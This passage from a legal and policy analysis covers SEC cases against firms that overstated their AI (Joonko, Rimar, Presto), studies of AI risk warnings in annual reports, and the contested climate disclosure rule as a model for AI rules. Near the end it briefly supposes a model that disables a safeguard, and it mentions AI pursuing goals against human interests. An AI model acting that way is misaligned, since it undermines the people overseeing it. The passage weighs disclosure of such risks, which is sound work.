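Materiality is another obstacle. A robo-adviser that lies about its algorithm is lying about its whole product, whereas a large bank that exaggerates what its chatbot can do may have said nothing that would change the value of its shares. The bank's claim may also be vague enough to count as puffery. Without scienter, the SEC can charge a listed company only over statements in the offer or sale of securities or over inaccurate reports, which might not cover a false claim in an interview.

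### Joonko and private companies

Joonko was a private start-up that claimed to use AI to match employers with job candidates from underrepresented groups, especially people who had reached the final round at another company but were not hired. In June 2024 the SEC sued Joonko's founder and chief executive, Ilit Raz. According to Debevoise's *SEC Targets AI Washing in Private Capital Markets* (2024), this was the first AI-washing case that the SEC took to court instead of settling at the outset.

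In its complaint, the SEC (2024) alleged that Raz raised at least $21 million from at least 27 investors by lying about nearly every part of the business. She told them that Joonko had 153 companies on its platform in 2021 and $2.2 million in annual recurring revenue. She later admitted that Joonko had never had more than 30 companies, and the SEC put the revenue at no more than $100,000. She allegedly forged contracts and bank statements to support her figures. She also claimed that Joonko used "seven different AI algorithms" and that its matching was "automated from end to end", but the SEC alleged that Joonko did not use the processes she described.

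The SEC charged Raz under Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act and Rule 10b-5, and alleged scienter throughout. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Ilit Raz* (2024), describes false claims about customers and revenue but no specific lie about AI. Raz pleaded guilty to securities fraud, according to a September 2026 report in CTech's *Joonko* coverage. The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* reported that she had raised around $27 million.

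Before the Joonko case, the SEC's campaign against AI washing had covered only advisers, brokers and companies raising money from the public (Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, 2024, *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*). The case extended the campaign to start-ups that raise money privately. Raz made the claim about end-to-end automation in an interview with a technology website, so the SEC was willing to use a founder's remarks to the press as well as her presentations to investors. The same rules apply to a frontier developer that raises billions of dollars from private investors.

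For its $17 million funding round in 2022, Joonko filed only a Form D, a short notice that a company is selling shares without registering them. Nobody could have used that form to check its algorithms or customers. The fraud came to light in 2023 because a suspicious investor asked for bank records and board members then began to investigate. The public, and researchers who wanted to know whether the AI worked, could not have demanded those records.

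### Rimar Capital

Rimar consisted of a holding company and an advisory firm, both run from the California home of their only employee, Itai Liptz. The SEC's *In the Matter of Rimar Capital USA, Inc.* (2024) found that Liptz and a board member, Clifford Boro, raised $3.725 million from 45 investors between May 2022 and April 2023. In return, they promised the investors shares in the holding company if it later raised more money. At least 20 of the investors also became clients of the advisory firm.

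Liptz and Boro told investors that the advisory firm had an AI-driven platform for trading shares and crypto assets. It had no trading application when they were raising the money, and it never had a platform for trading either. The technology they described seemed to belong to several overseas businesses that Rimar did not own. They also presented those businesses' assets and investment returns as Rimar's own. They claimed that Rimar managed between $16 million and $20 million, but it managed less than $2 million in 2022, when most of the investors bought in.

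The SEC charged Liptz with fraud under Rule 10b-5, Section 17(a) and the Advisers Act, because he controlled the company and knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the statements were false. It charged Boro only with negligence, under Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3). Boro had relied on Liptz for the accuracy of what he sent out, but the SEC found that he should have known better "had he exercised reasonable care as a board member." The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in “AI Washing” Scheme* drew attention to this finding, since it means a director who helps sell a company's AI cannot simply trust the founder's description of it.

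All of them settled in October 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. Liptz paid a $250,000 penalty and Boro paid $60,000. Liptz also accepted a bar from the investment industry but can apply to return after five years. He had spent some of the investors' money on himself, and he made up for it by writing off $213,611 of his earlier advances to the companies. The SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2026) approved a plan to share the $310,000 in penalties among the investors, which is about 8 percent of what they put in.

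### Presto Automation

Presto sold Presto Voice, a product that took orders from drivers at fast-food restaurants. The company listed on Nasdaq in September 2022 by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private business to merge with. The SEC's case over Presto Voice, settled on January 14, 2025, appears to have been its first AI-washing case against a public company, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025). Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months earlier.

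The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc.* (2025) identifies three misleading claims. Until September 2022, Presto called the speech recognition in its product "our technology", although all the units in commercial use ran on another company's technology, Hi Auto's. Presto mentioned Hi Auto as a partner in one press release, but the SEC found that this did not tell investors how much Presto depended on Hi Auto.

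Presto then began installing units with its own technology and claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. In fact, the software turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India. The workers typed in every order, and the software read back a confirmation. Presto began testing a better version in June 2023, but workers still entered about 70 percent of its orders.

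The third claim was that Presto's product completed 95 percent or more of orders without "intervention", but Presto counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by the workers abroad. In January 2023 an executive objected that Presto was advertising high accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans." For the Hi Auto units, Presto passed on Hi Auto's figures without checking them or disclosing their source. A company that sells products built on someone else's AI model can therefore be responsible for performance figures it did not produce.

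To show that these claims were material, the SEC cited a stock analyst who did not know how many orders people were taking until Presto disclosed it in November 2023. Presto did so only after learning that the SEC was investigating. The company took three filings, from October to December, to give a full account, including that the version installed at most locations needed a person for every order. The investigation alone led Presto to correct its filings, so outsiders who follow AI companies got accurate information about this product more than a year before the penalty stage.

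The SEC charged Presto under Section 17(a)(2), citing securities it sold while the claims were in circulation, including an offering that raised about $49.8 million. It also charged Presto with filing inaccurate reports and with having no proper process for checking them. Nobody at the company was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Despite the internal messages, the SEC did not allege scienter, and it named no executive in the order.

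Presto paid no fine. In its summary of the case, the SEC (2025) attributed this to the company's cooperation and its efforts to fix the problem. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) adds another reason from the order, the company's financial condition. A fine would have taken money from a failing company whose shareholders the false claims had already harmed. But without a fine or charges against any executive, the settlement had little consequence for the people who made the claims.

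### What the five cases had in common

| Case | What the firm claimed about AI | What the SEC found or alleged | Provisions | Scienter charged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | AI used clients' data to pick investments | No algorithm ever used the data | Advisers Act Sections 206(2) and 206(4), Marketing Rule, Compliance Rule | No | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | AI-driven forecasts; first regulated AI adviser | No such forecasts; no evidence of being first | Same as Delphia | No | $175,000 penalty |
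| Joonko's founder, June 2024 | Seven AI algorithms and fully automated matching | Joonko did not use these processes | Section 17(a), Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Guilty plea in the criminal case, reported in 2026 |
| Rimar, October 2024 | AI-driven platform for trading shares and crypto | No such platform | Section 17(a), Rule 10b-5, Advisers Act Sections 206(1) and 206(2) | Yes for Liptz, no for Boro | $310,000 in penalties; industry bar for Liptz |
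| Presto, January 2025 | Its own AI replaced human order takers | Another firm's AI at first, then workers abroad | Section 17(a)(2), Section 13(a) of the 1934 Act and related rules | No | Order to stop violations; no fine |

All five cases were about whether the AI existed, worked as described or belonged to the firm, not whether a model was dangerous. The firms overstated what their AI could do, whereas a developer that hid a safety problem would be understating how harmful its AI was. An investigator can settle most questions about existence and ownership by looking at the software and the contracts. Finding out whether a developer misdescribed a model's dangers could require expert judgment about how the developer tested the model and what the results meant.

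Presto's completion rate most resembles the figures that matter for safety. The rate was a real measurement, but investors could not tell what Presto had left out of the count. A developer could mislead people in the same way by reporting how often its model refuses dangerous requests without saying which requests the test included.

### Small targets and ordinary fraud

The SEC can be criticized for picking easy opponents in these cases. The fines totaled $710,000, less than half a percent of the $200 million Boeing paid in 2022. Delphia managed about as much money as a few wealthy families might have, Rimar had one employee, and Joonko and Presto were already failing when the SEC acted. None of these companies built frontier models. Larger companies that exaggerated their AI faced a greater risk from private class actions than from the SEC.

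Another criticism is that the SEC put a fashionable label on ordinary fraud. Gurbir Grewal, its enforcement director, came close to agreeing when he called the Joonko scheme "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords" in the announcement of the charges (SEC, 2024). The D&O Diary's *SEC Files AI Washing Enforcement Action Against AI Based Start Up Founder* (2024) observed that the agency had stressed the AI side of the case, yet the complaint deals with AI only after longer passages on customers, job candidates and revenue.

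One way to test this criticism is to remove the AI claims from each case. Joonko would still be a serious fraud, as the criminal indictment shows. Rimar's invented assets and returns would still be enough for a case, and so would Global Predictions' nonexistent tax service. But the SEC would have had little to charge at Delphia and nothing of substance at Presto. The criticism is therefore right about three of the five cases. Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) notes that the SEC did not use the term "AI washing" for Presto, though that case fits the term better than most.

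Lawyers who advise financial firms were fairly comfortable with the standard the SEC applied. Mayer Brown saw the SEC applying the old principle that advisers should do what they say they do, not trying to make new rules through enforcement. Davis Polk thought the core issue in the two adviser cases "could not be simpler". The orders suggest that a company should not describe a plan as a working product or call a supplier's model its own. If it publishes a rate of automation, it should say whose work it has counted. After the Presto case, Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’* told listed companies to expect scrutiny of their press releases, social media posts and earnings calls as well as their filings.

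The guidance is weaker as law because four of the five cases ended in settlements in which nobody admitted anything, and the SEC's orders against Rimar and Presto state that their findings do not bind anyone else. Raz pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether her claims about AI were false or mattered to investors. A large company fighting a similar charge could therefore still argue that its statement was puffery, immaterial, or a fair description of a product in which AI played some part. A lawyer quoted in InvestmentNews' *Another AI-washing case shows where SEC is headed* (2024) said that the SEC had kept to "black-and-white" allegations but might move into grayer areas. The SEC had not done so by the time Gensler left, and its next prominent case, against the founder of the shopping app Nate in April 2025, again involved human workers doing what the company said its AI did.

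## What annual reports say about AI risk, 2020 to 2026

Listed companies are more likely to discuss AI as a risk than as part of their business. For the 2024 reporting year, 43 percent of companies filing annual reports in the United States mentioned AI in their risk factors, while only about a quarter mentioned it in the section describing their business. The SEC's first AI cases, by contrast, involved a few small firms that exaggerated what their AI could do.

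### The study of 30,000 filings

Those figures come from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at Maastricht University. The researchers collected more than 30,000 Forms 10-K that over 7,000 companies filed for the years 2020 to 2024. They split each filing into its standard sections and searched for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake". The search found more than 110,000 matches in about 50,700 different sentences. The researchers read a random sample of 385 matches, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not estimate how many passages about AI the search missed, so the true shares are probably a little higher.

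In 2020, 13 percent of companies mentioned AI in their annual reports, and 4 percent mentioned it in their risk factors. By 2024, those shares had risen to 51 and 43 percent. The share mentioning AI in their risk factors was still about 6 percent in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost all of its growth came after that year. In 2024, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business section, and only 7 percent did the reverse. Banks and real estate companies, for example, wrote about AI as a risk much more often than as part of their business.

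The researchers read passages from 50 filings for 2024 to find out what the warnings said. The filings came from the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time but did not mention AI in their business section. Two of the researchers separately labeled each of 444 sentences. Their agreement ranged from 82 percent on competitive risks to nearly 96 percent on reputational risks.

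Companies mentioned legal risks most often, including new regulation, compliance costs, lawsuits and intellectual property disputes. Competitive risks came next, mainly falling behind rivals or spending heavily on AI for little return. Many companies also described harms that reach beyond the business, especially AI-assisted cyberattacks, leaks of private data, and AI errors. The largest technology companies tended to blame such harms on other people's misuse or faulty data, and rarely acknowledged that they had built the systems.

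Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that many disclosures were generic or lacked details about what the company was doing about a risk, but they did not count how often companies gave those details.

### What a keyword count can show

A keyword count measures well how far and how fast a subject has spread through filings, but it gives a passing reference the same weight as two pages of analysis. In 2024 companies averaged only 2.7 different sentences about AI in their risk factors. About a tenth of the sentences that the researchers selected for close reading were headings or vague remarks that described no risk. A count also can't distinguish a company that faces a new danger from one whose lawyers added a warning after seeing a competitor's.

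Companies' statements about using AI seem to reflect what they do. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, found that these statements closely matched the companies' advertisements for AI jobs. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the warnings, by checking whether companies that warn about AI go on to have more AI failures, more lawsuits or worse share returns. Without such a test, the rise in warnings is good evidence that companies and their lawyers are thinking about AI, but weak evidence that the companies are in more danger.

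### Newer counts

Most of the largest American companies now report AI as a risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of companies in the S&P 500 share index that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025 (*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*). It later put the 2025 figure at 83 percent (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). The group's definition of AI includes robotics and automation (Fortune, 2025), which raises its figures. The Center for Audit Quality, an accounting industry group, counted any mention of AI and found that 448 S&P 500 companies mentioned it in their reports for 2024, up from 359 the year before (*Hot Topics & Form 10-K*, 2025).

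Autonomy's *Their capital at risk* (2025) found that 380 of the S&P 500 companies had added or expanded text about AI risk within a year.

The most informative newer count comes from Britain, where companies must also describe their main risks each year. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. They used keywords to find passages about AI, then used Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash to label each passage and rate how specific it was. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Among 339 reports collected by April 2026, it was 66.4 percent, but that figure will change as more companies report. The British figures are grouped by year of publication, so the 2025 reports mostly cover 2024, and their share is very close to the American share for 2024.

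Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with a person's on 474 passages. The model found 97 percent of the passages that described an AI risk, and 82 percent of the passages it flagged did describe one. It was much less reliable at identifying the kind of risk. These results may overstate the model's accuracy, because only one person labeled the passages and then reconsidered every disagreement after seeing the model's answer.

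| Who counted | Companies | What they counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All that filed a Form 10-K | AI terms in the risk factors | 4% for 2020 | 43% for 2024 |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | AI disclosed as a risk | 12% in 2023 | 83% in 2025 |
| Center for Audit Quality | S&P 500 | Any mention of AI | 359 companies for 2023 | 448 companies for 2024 |
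| Jaworski and Sutton | Listed in the UK | Passages that attribute a risk to AI | 2.8% of reports in 2020 | 41.2% of reports in 2025 |

Company size explains much of the gap between these figures. In Britain, 69 percent of reports from the 100 largest companies mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared with 6 percent of reports from companies on AIM, the London market for smaller companies. AIM companies also follow lighter governance rules.

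### Generic and specific warnings

Jaworski and Sutton sorted the warnings into three levels. A boilerplate warning could appear unchanged in almost any company's report. A moderate one names an area, such as regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it. A substantive one describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to make three high-risk systems comply with the European Union's AI Act by a stated date.

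Of the 643 British reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 67 were substantive, or about one in ten. Those 67 were 4.3 percent of all reports, which is the closest available measure of how often companies describe mitigation. The figure is probably somewhat low because each report's rating reflects its most common kind of passage, so a report with one detailed passage and five vague ones would not count. Since 2023, the share of substantive reports among those that mention AI risk has stayed near a tenth, while the number of warnings has grown several times over.

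American filings for 2024 contain similar contrasts. Meta warned that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". Almost any company could write that about almost any technology, and no later event could prove it false. Cognizant, which provides computer services to businesses, wrote that new AI applications require "significant investment to test for security, accuracy, bias, and other variables", and that this work could reduce its profit margins. Investors learn from this what the tests look for and how their cost could affect earnings, but not whether any system has failed one.

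A Blackstone infrastructure fund was franker, writing that neither its sponsor nor the businesses it invests in could fully validate how AI systems turn inputs into outputs, or how accurate the process is. The statement discloses a real limit on oversight but doesn't identify any system the fund depends on.

### Why lawyers favor broad warnings

Broad warnings about AI risk take little work to write, partly because law firms circulate examples that companies can adapt. BCLP (2024), for example, reproduced Meta's AI risk factor in a guide for other companies. A company can also reuse a broad warning every year, since new products rarely make it wrong.

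Investors often sue, claiming that a company described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, as in the Google case of 2021. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case against Facebook but dismissed it without settling the law. In response, Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* (2026) recommended that companies introduce their risk factors as statements of opinion about the future. Its suggested wording adds that "references to past events are provided by way of example only" and do not indicate whether a risk has already occurred. If a company uses this wording, readers can't conclude that it has had no AI failures just because its warnings mention none.

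A detailed warning could show rivals which supplier a company relies on or where its product performs badly. Jaworski and Sutton think commercial secrecy and fear of lawsuits may explain some of the vagueness they found. They also suggest more innocent reasons: some boards may not yet have the expertise or internal data to be specific, and annual reports may encourage hedged language about anything new. The wording alone can't show which explanation is right.

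Vague warnings carry some legal risk too, because one that would fit any company may not be meaningful enough for the safe harbor. Companies may also worry too much about giving details. In a 2025 case against Walmart, described by Gibson Dunn, a federal appeals court held that a company does not commit fraud merely by describing one matter in more detail than another. A company that explains one AI risk fully therefore doesn't have to explain every other risk at the same length. Eric Juergens, a lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton, said in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* that being specific also makes questions from SEC staff less likely.

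### What SEC staff ask about AI

Those questions come in comment letters, and the company must answer them or revise its filing. Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) notes that the SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI. The staff therefore rely on general rules about material facts and misleading statements. In December 2024 Cicely LaMothe, a senior official in Erik Gerding's division, echoed his guidance against boilerplate about AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Warns Companies Against ‘Boilerplate’ Disclosures on AI* (2024).

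*SEC Comment Letter Trend*, by Mogilevich, Ho and Bee, identifies at least 92 comments about AI, addressed to 56 companies, in a sample of letters from 2021 to October 2024. In about 61 percent of the comments, SEC staff asked how a company used its AI or what risks came with it. About 30 percent challenged claims that the company had not supported, and 17 percent asked what the company meant by AI or related terms. Some comments fell into more than one group.

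In individual comments, the staff asked one company why its software counted as AI rather than as an ordinary algorithm, another who would be liable if its AI misjudged a borrower's creditworthiness, and a third how it validated its models and how often. The question about validation is the closest to one about safety tests, but none of the comments that Mogilevich and colleagues quote concerns a model that could cause mass harm.

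Phunware, a small Texas company that makes mobile apps, had announced a generative AI platform that would let small businesses create their own apps. In a letter on December 4, 2024, SEC staff asked the company to define AI, explain how it differed from the company's existing automation, and give each product's stage of development (SEC, 2024). They also told Phunware to add a risk factor about its reliance on AI.

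Phunware (2024) answered most of these questions two weeks later. It said its AI would at first be GPT technology, the kind behind ChatGPT, and that it used proprietary algorithms created by others. One AI assistant was still in development and another was a prototype. Phunware already used AI to create configuration files for its apps, but not for the other automated steps in building the apps.

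Phunware did not agree to add the risk factor right away, arguing that its AI work had been at too early a stage for a separate warning to be material. It pointed to an existing warning that investments in new technologies might fail, and offered to add tailored warnings later, "as warranted". Yet in the same letter it described its move to an AI-powered platform as "a material change in its corporate strategy". A change of strategy can matter to investors before its particular risks are clear, but that is a weak reason to say nothing specific about them. In response to the SEC, Phunware did disclose useful facts about its technology, but it did so in correspondence, and the only firm change it promised to make to its annual report concerned its internal controls.

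SEC staff continued to ask companies about AI in 2025. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reports that they asked about companies' policies for governing AI, how widely customers had adopted it, and how regulation might affect the companies. An SEC advisory committee has proposed more standard disclosures, including a definition of AI.

### Actual harm, catastrophic misuse and loss of control

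Companies that warn about AI almost never report that it has harmed anyone. Jaworski and Sutton had their model flag passages about specific past incidents, checked the results themselves, and found real AI-caused incidents in four of the 9,821 reports. Incidents are certainly more common than that, so annual reports are a poor place to look for them.

Nobody appears to have counted warnings about AI catastrophes across all listed companies, but the detailed samples suggest that they are very rare outside the AI industry. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities in the 50 American filings. Their breakdown has no entries for AI that pursues its own goals against human interests, a risk included in the taxonomy they used. More than half of the 50 companies disclosed risks in a category that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That category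 is too broad to show whether any company had weapons in mind, and the passage the researchers quote, from the energy technology company Baker Hughes, is about cyberattacks.

The British study has no category for loss of control. The nearest category, national security, appeared in 2.7 percent of reports in 2025. To check whether their ten categories left anything out, Jaworski and Sutton had the model label 100 warnings without a preset list, and every label fit one of the ten. A sample that small could easily miss a rare warning.

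Disclosure rules make warnings about an AI catastrophe unlikely, because the rules focus on risks specific to a company's own business. A supermarket chain whose directors feared such a catastrophe would have little reason to mention it, because the danger would not be specific to supermarkets. But the same rules could require a warning from a frontier developer, whose own models might cause the catastrophe.

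## The fight over the SEC's climate disclosure rule, 2010 to 2026

If general rules mostly produce generic warnings about AI, the SEC could in principle write a rule that lists what companies must say about AI risk. It adopted a similar rule on climate change in March 2024. That rule never took effect, and the SEC now argues that it had no power to adopt it. No court has ruled on that argument, but the arguments on each side suggest what challenges a rule on AI risk would face.

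### From guidance to a rule

In February 2010 the SEC issued guidance on how its existing disclosure requirements could apply to climate matters, such as a new emissions law that would raise a company's costs. The guidance covered the requirements to discuss a company's business, lawsuits, risk factors and known trends, and it created no new duties. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some of the resulting disclosures were generic and gave no figures.

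On March 21, 2022, under Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed a detailed climate disclosure rule. Supporters said it would make climate information more reliable and easier to compare between companies. Opponents said the SEC lacked the authority and that companies would have to publish a mass of trivia. Much of the opposition concerned "Scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses within the federal government, asked the SEC in 2022 to reconsider how broad the Scope 3 part of the proposal was, according to the office's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

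The SEC dropped the Scope 3 requirement and narrowed much of the rest of the rule before approving it 3-2 on March 6, 2024.

| Subject | Proposal, March 2022 | Final rule, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations (Scope 1) and purchased energy (Scope 2) | Every company, material or not | Larger companies only, and only if material |
| Emissions from suppliers and customers (Scope 3) | Most companies, if material or part of a company target | Nothing |
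| Financial statements | Effects of severe weather and of the shift to cleaner energy, at 1 percent of any line in the accounts | Costs and losses from severe weather and other natural conditions, at 1 percent of pre-tax income or of shareholders' equity |
| Board of directors | How it oversees climate risk, and whether any director has climate expertise | How it oversees climate risk |

Companies would also have had to disclose any climate risk reasonably likely to have a material effect on them, how they managed it, and any climate targets that materially affected the business. Outside reviewers would eventually have checked the emissions figures. Nearly every listed company would have had to start complying by its 2027 financial year.

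### How the SEC stopped defending its own rule

Republican-led states, energy companies and business groups sued within days, and a judicial panel sent all the cases to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, in St. Louis. On April 4, 2024, the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided the cases.

The court never decided whether the rule was lawful. On March 27, 2025, two months after Gensler left, the commissioners voted to stop defending the rule, but they did not repeal it. In July the SEC told the court it had no plans to reconsider the rule and asked for a decision. A judgment that the SEC lacked authority would have been much harder for a later Commission to undo than a repeal. On September 12 the court declined to rule. It paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal public process or resumed defending it, because deciding the rule's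 future was the agency's responsibility.

On May 7, 2026, the SEC told the court that it would not resume defending the rule, according to Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026). Three weeks later it proposed to rescind the whole rule, and it took public comments until August 3. As of early December the SEC does not appear to have held a final vote, so the rule remains adopted but suspended. Repeal could also end up in court, as Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reported that investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal.

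### The SEC's authority

The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items that a registration statement must contain. It also lets the SEC require "such other information" as is necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. In 2024 the SEC read this clause as permission to require climate information that investors considered important, and it cited environmental disclosures it had required since the 1970s.

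The present Commission reads the clause much more narrowly. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that any added item must resemble the ones Congress listed, which concern a company's business or finances, because otherwise the agency could demand disclosure on any subject some investors cared about. The proposal adds that the 1934 Act's section on registering shares for trading contains no similar power to add items. It also gives little weight to the 1970s precedent, because a separate environmental statute prompted those requirements and they covered little beyond the material costs of complying with environmental law.

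This reading is most persuasive against the duty to describe the board's oversight of climate risk, which applied even where the risk was not material. It is a weaker reason to reject climate as a subject of disclosure altogether. A company's hurricane losses are part of its finances, and the SEC accepts that existing disclosure items already cover climate matters when they materially affect a company. The SEC objects mainly to how detailed the rule was and how many companies it covered.

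The challengers also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance. The SEC now agrees. It notes that Congress has considered several climate disclosure bills without passing one, and has already put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of collecting emissions data. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes a blunter statement of this argument, that Congress knows how to tell the SEC to regulate emissions if it wants to. The SEC adds that states traditionally govern how boards run companies.

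In 2024 the SEC answered that it was requiring disclosure, which is its ordinary job, and took no position on how companies should manage climate risk. The disagreement is about whether a detailed disclosure rule amounts to regulating conduct. Every disclosure rule influences conduct to some extent. For example, companies that must publish executives' pay think harder about it. But requiring companies to disclose transition plans, internal carbon prices and board oversight comes closer to regulating how they are managed than requiring them to report storm losses. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court would not owe deference to either Commission's view.

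### Compelled speech and the conflict minerals ruling

The rule's challengers also objected under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products or services, but the challengers argued that climate disclosures were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

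The best precedent for opponents of the climate rule was a case about conflict minerals. In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to make companies investigate and report whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to state, in their reports and on their websites, that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington held 2–1 that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. The majority thought it made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. The dissenting judge considered it a factual statement whose meaning a company could explain to readers.

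The 2015 ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, because the manufacturers had raised no free-speech objection to the rest of the report, and companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file. Defenders of the climate rule could therefore argue that a figure for tons of carbon dioxide is much less like an admission of wrongdoing than the label was, and that securities law has required companies to give investors factual statements since 1933. The current SEC argues for rescinding the climate rule on grounds of authority and policy, not free speech. But the ruling shows that a disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if Congress ordered it.

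### Cost and the rules that already exist

In 2024 the SEC estimated that complying with the rule would cost a company from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000 a year, averaged over the first ten years. In its 2026 proposal, it estimated that rescinding the rule would save a total of about $4.9 billion a year. The strongest argument about cost is that a company must measure its emissions before it can tell whether they are material, as the SEC points out. Limiting the requirement to material emissions would therefore have reduced disclosure by more than it reduced costs.

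Supporters replied that standard figures would help investors compare companies and price their shares more accurately. The SEC now answers that companies would have based the figures on different methods and assumptions. This criticism is fair for emissions estimates but less fair for storm losses, which companies have to account for anyway.

The SEC also argues that the existing rules are enough, since companies must already disclose material climate effects and face liability for misleading statements. But in August, public pension managers told the agency that mandatory disclosure gives them valuable information they cannot always get otherwise (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The threat of liability is also weaker than the SEC suggests, because after the *Macquarie* decision private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over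 pure silence.

### Why the cybersecurity rule survived

The SEC proposed a rule on another specific risk, cybersecurity, in the same month as the climate rule and adopted it in July 2023, also by three votes to two. The rule created the Form 8-K item that requires companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it bars them from unreasonably delaying that decision. The Attorney General can postpone the filing if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Item 106 of Regulation S-K separately requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk and who oversees it.

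The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule remains fully in force, and nobody appears to have asked a court to strike it down. The most likely reason is that companies would need most of the information in the incident report anyway. A company under attack has to work out what the attackers took and how much the attack will cost, whereas many companies had never measured their emissions. Few people doubt that a serious breach can hurt shareholders, and the political parties disagree much less about cybersecurity than about climate change.

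Both cybersecurity requirements are being challenged, however. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) summarizes an April 2026 request from five banking and securities industry groups that the SEC repeal them. The groups argue that the annual item gives cybersecurity more prominence than any other risk, much as critics said of the climate rule, and that it has produced near-identical boilerplate. They also say that the four-day deadline forces companies to publish while an attack may still be under way, which alerts the attackers and invites lawsuits over incomplete early accounts. Criminals were aware of the deadline before it took effect in December 2023. A month earlier, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to report the attack.

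The annual item looks more vulnerable than the incident report. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists it among the requirements SEC officials have suggested trimming to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices."

### How a rule on AI risk would fare

In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, the SEC's current chair set four conditions for any disclosure requirement. It should fall within the agency's authority, focus on what is material, avoid dictating how companies behave in practice, and bring benefits likely to justify its cost. He has already raised one of the climate objections against AI disclosure. In December 2025, after an SEC advisory committee proposed standard AI disclosures, he said the existing rules were sufficient and warned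 against adding a requirement for every new development. How the other objections would apply to a rule on catastrophic AI risk is mostly inference.

The objection to the SEC's authority would apply in full to a rule that made every listed company report on AI, but it would be much weaker against a rule for frontier developers alone, because the safety of their models concerns their main product and therefore their business. The SEC itself distinguishes the climate rule, which would make nearly every company spend money to find out whether it has something to report, from its special requirements for oil and gas producers.

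The major questions doctrine would remain a serious obstacle to an SEC rule on AI disclosure, because AI is at least as important to the economy as climate policy, Congress has debated AI safety bills without passing a comprehensive law, and the SEC has no expertise in testing models. A challenger would have one fewer argument, though, since Congress has not given any agency a role in AI comparable to the EPA's role in collecting emissions data.

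A compelled-speech challenge to an AI disclosure rule would depend largely on the rule's wording. A developer could hardly object that reporting that a model disabled a safeguard on a certain date is controversial. Requiring the developer to say that its models might cause a catastrophe, or to estimate the odds, would be more like requiring the conflict minerals label. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it compelled them to give opinions on disputed subjects. xAI made a free-speech argument when it sued in December 2025 over a California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

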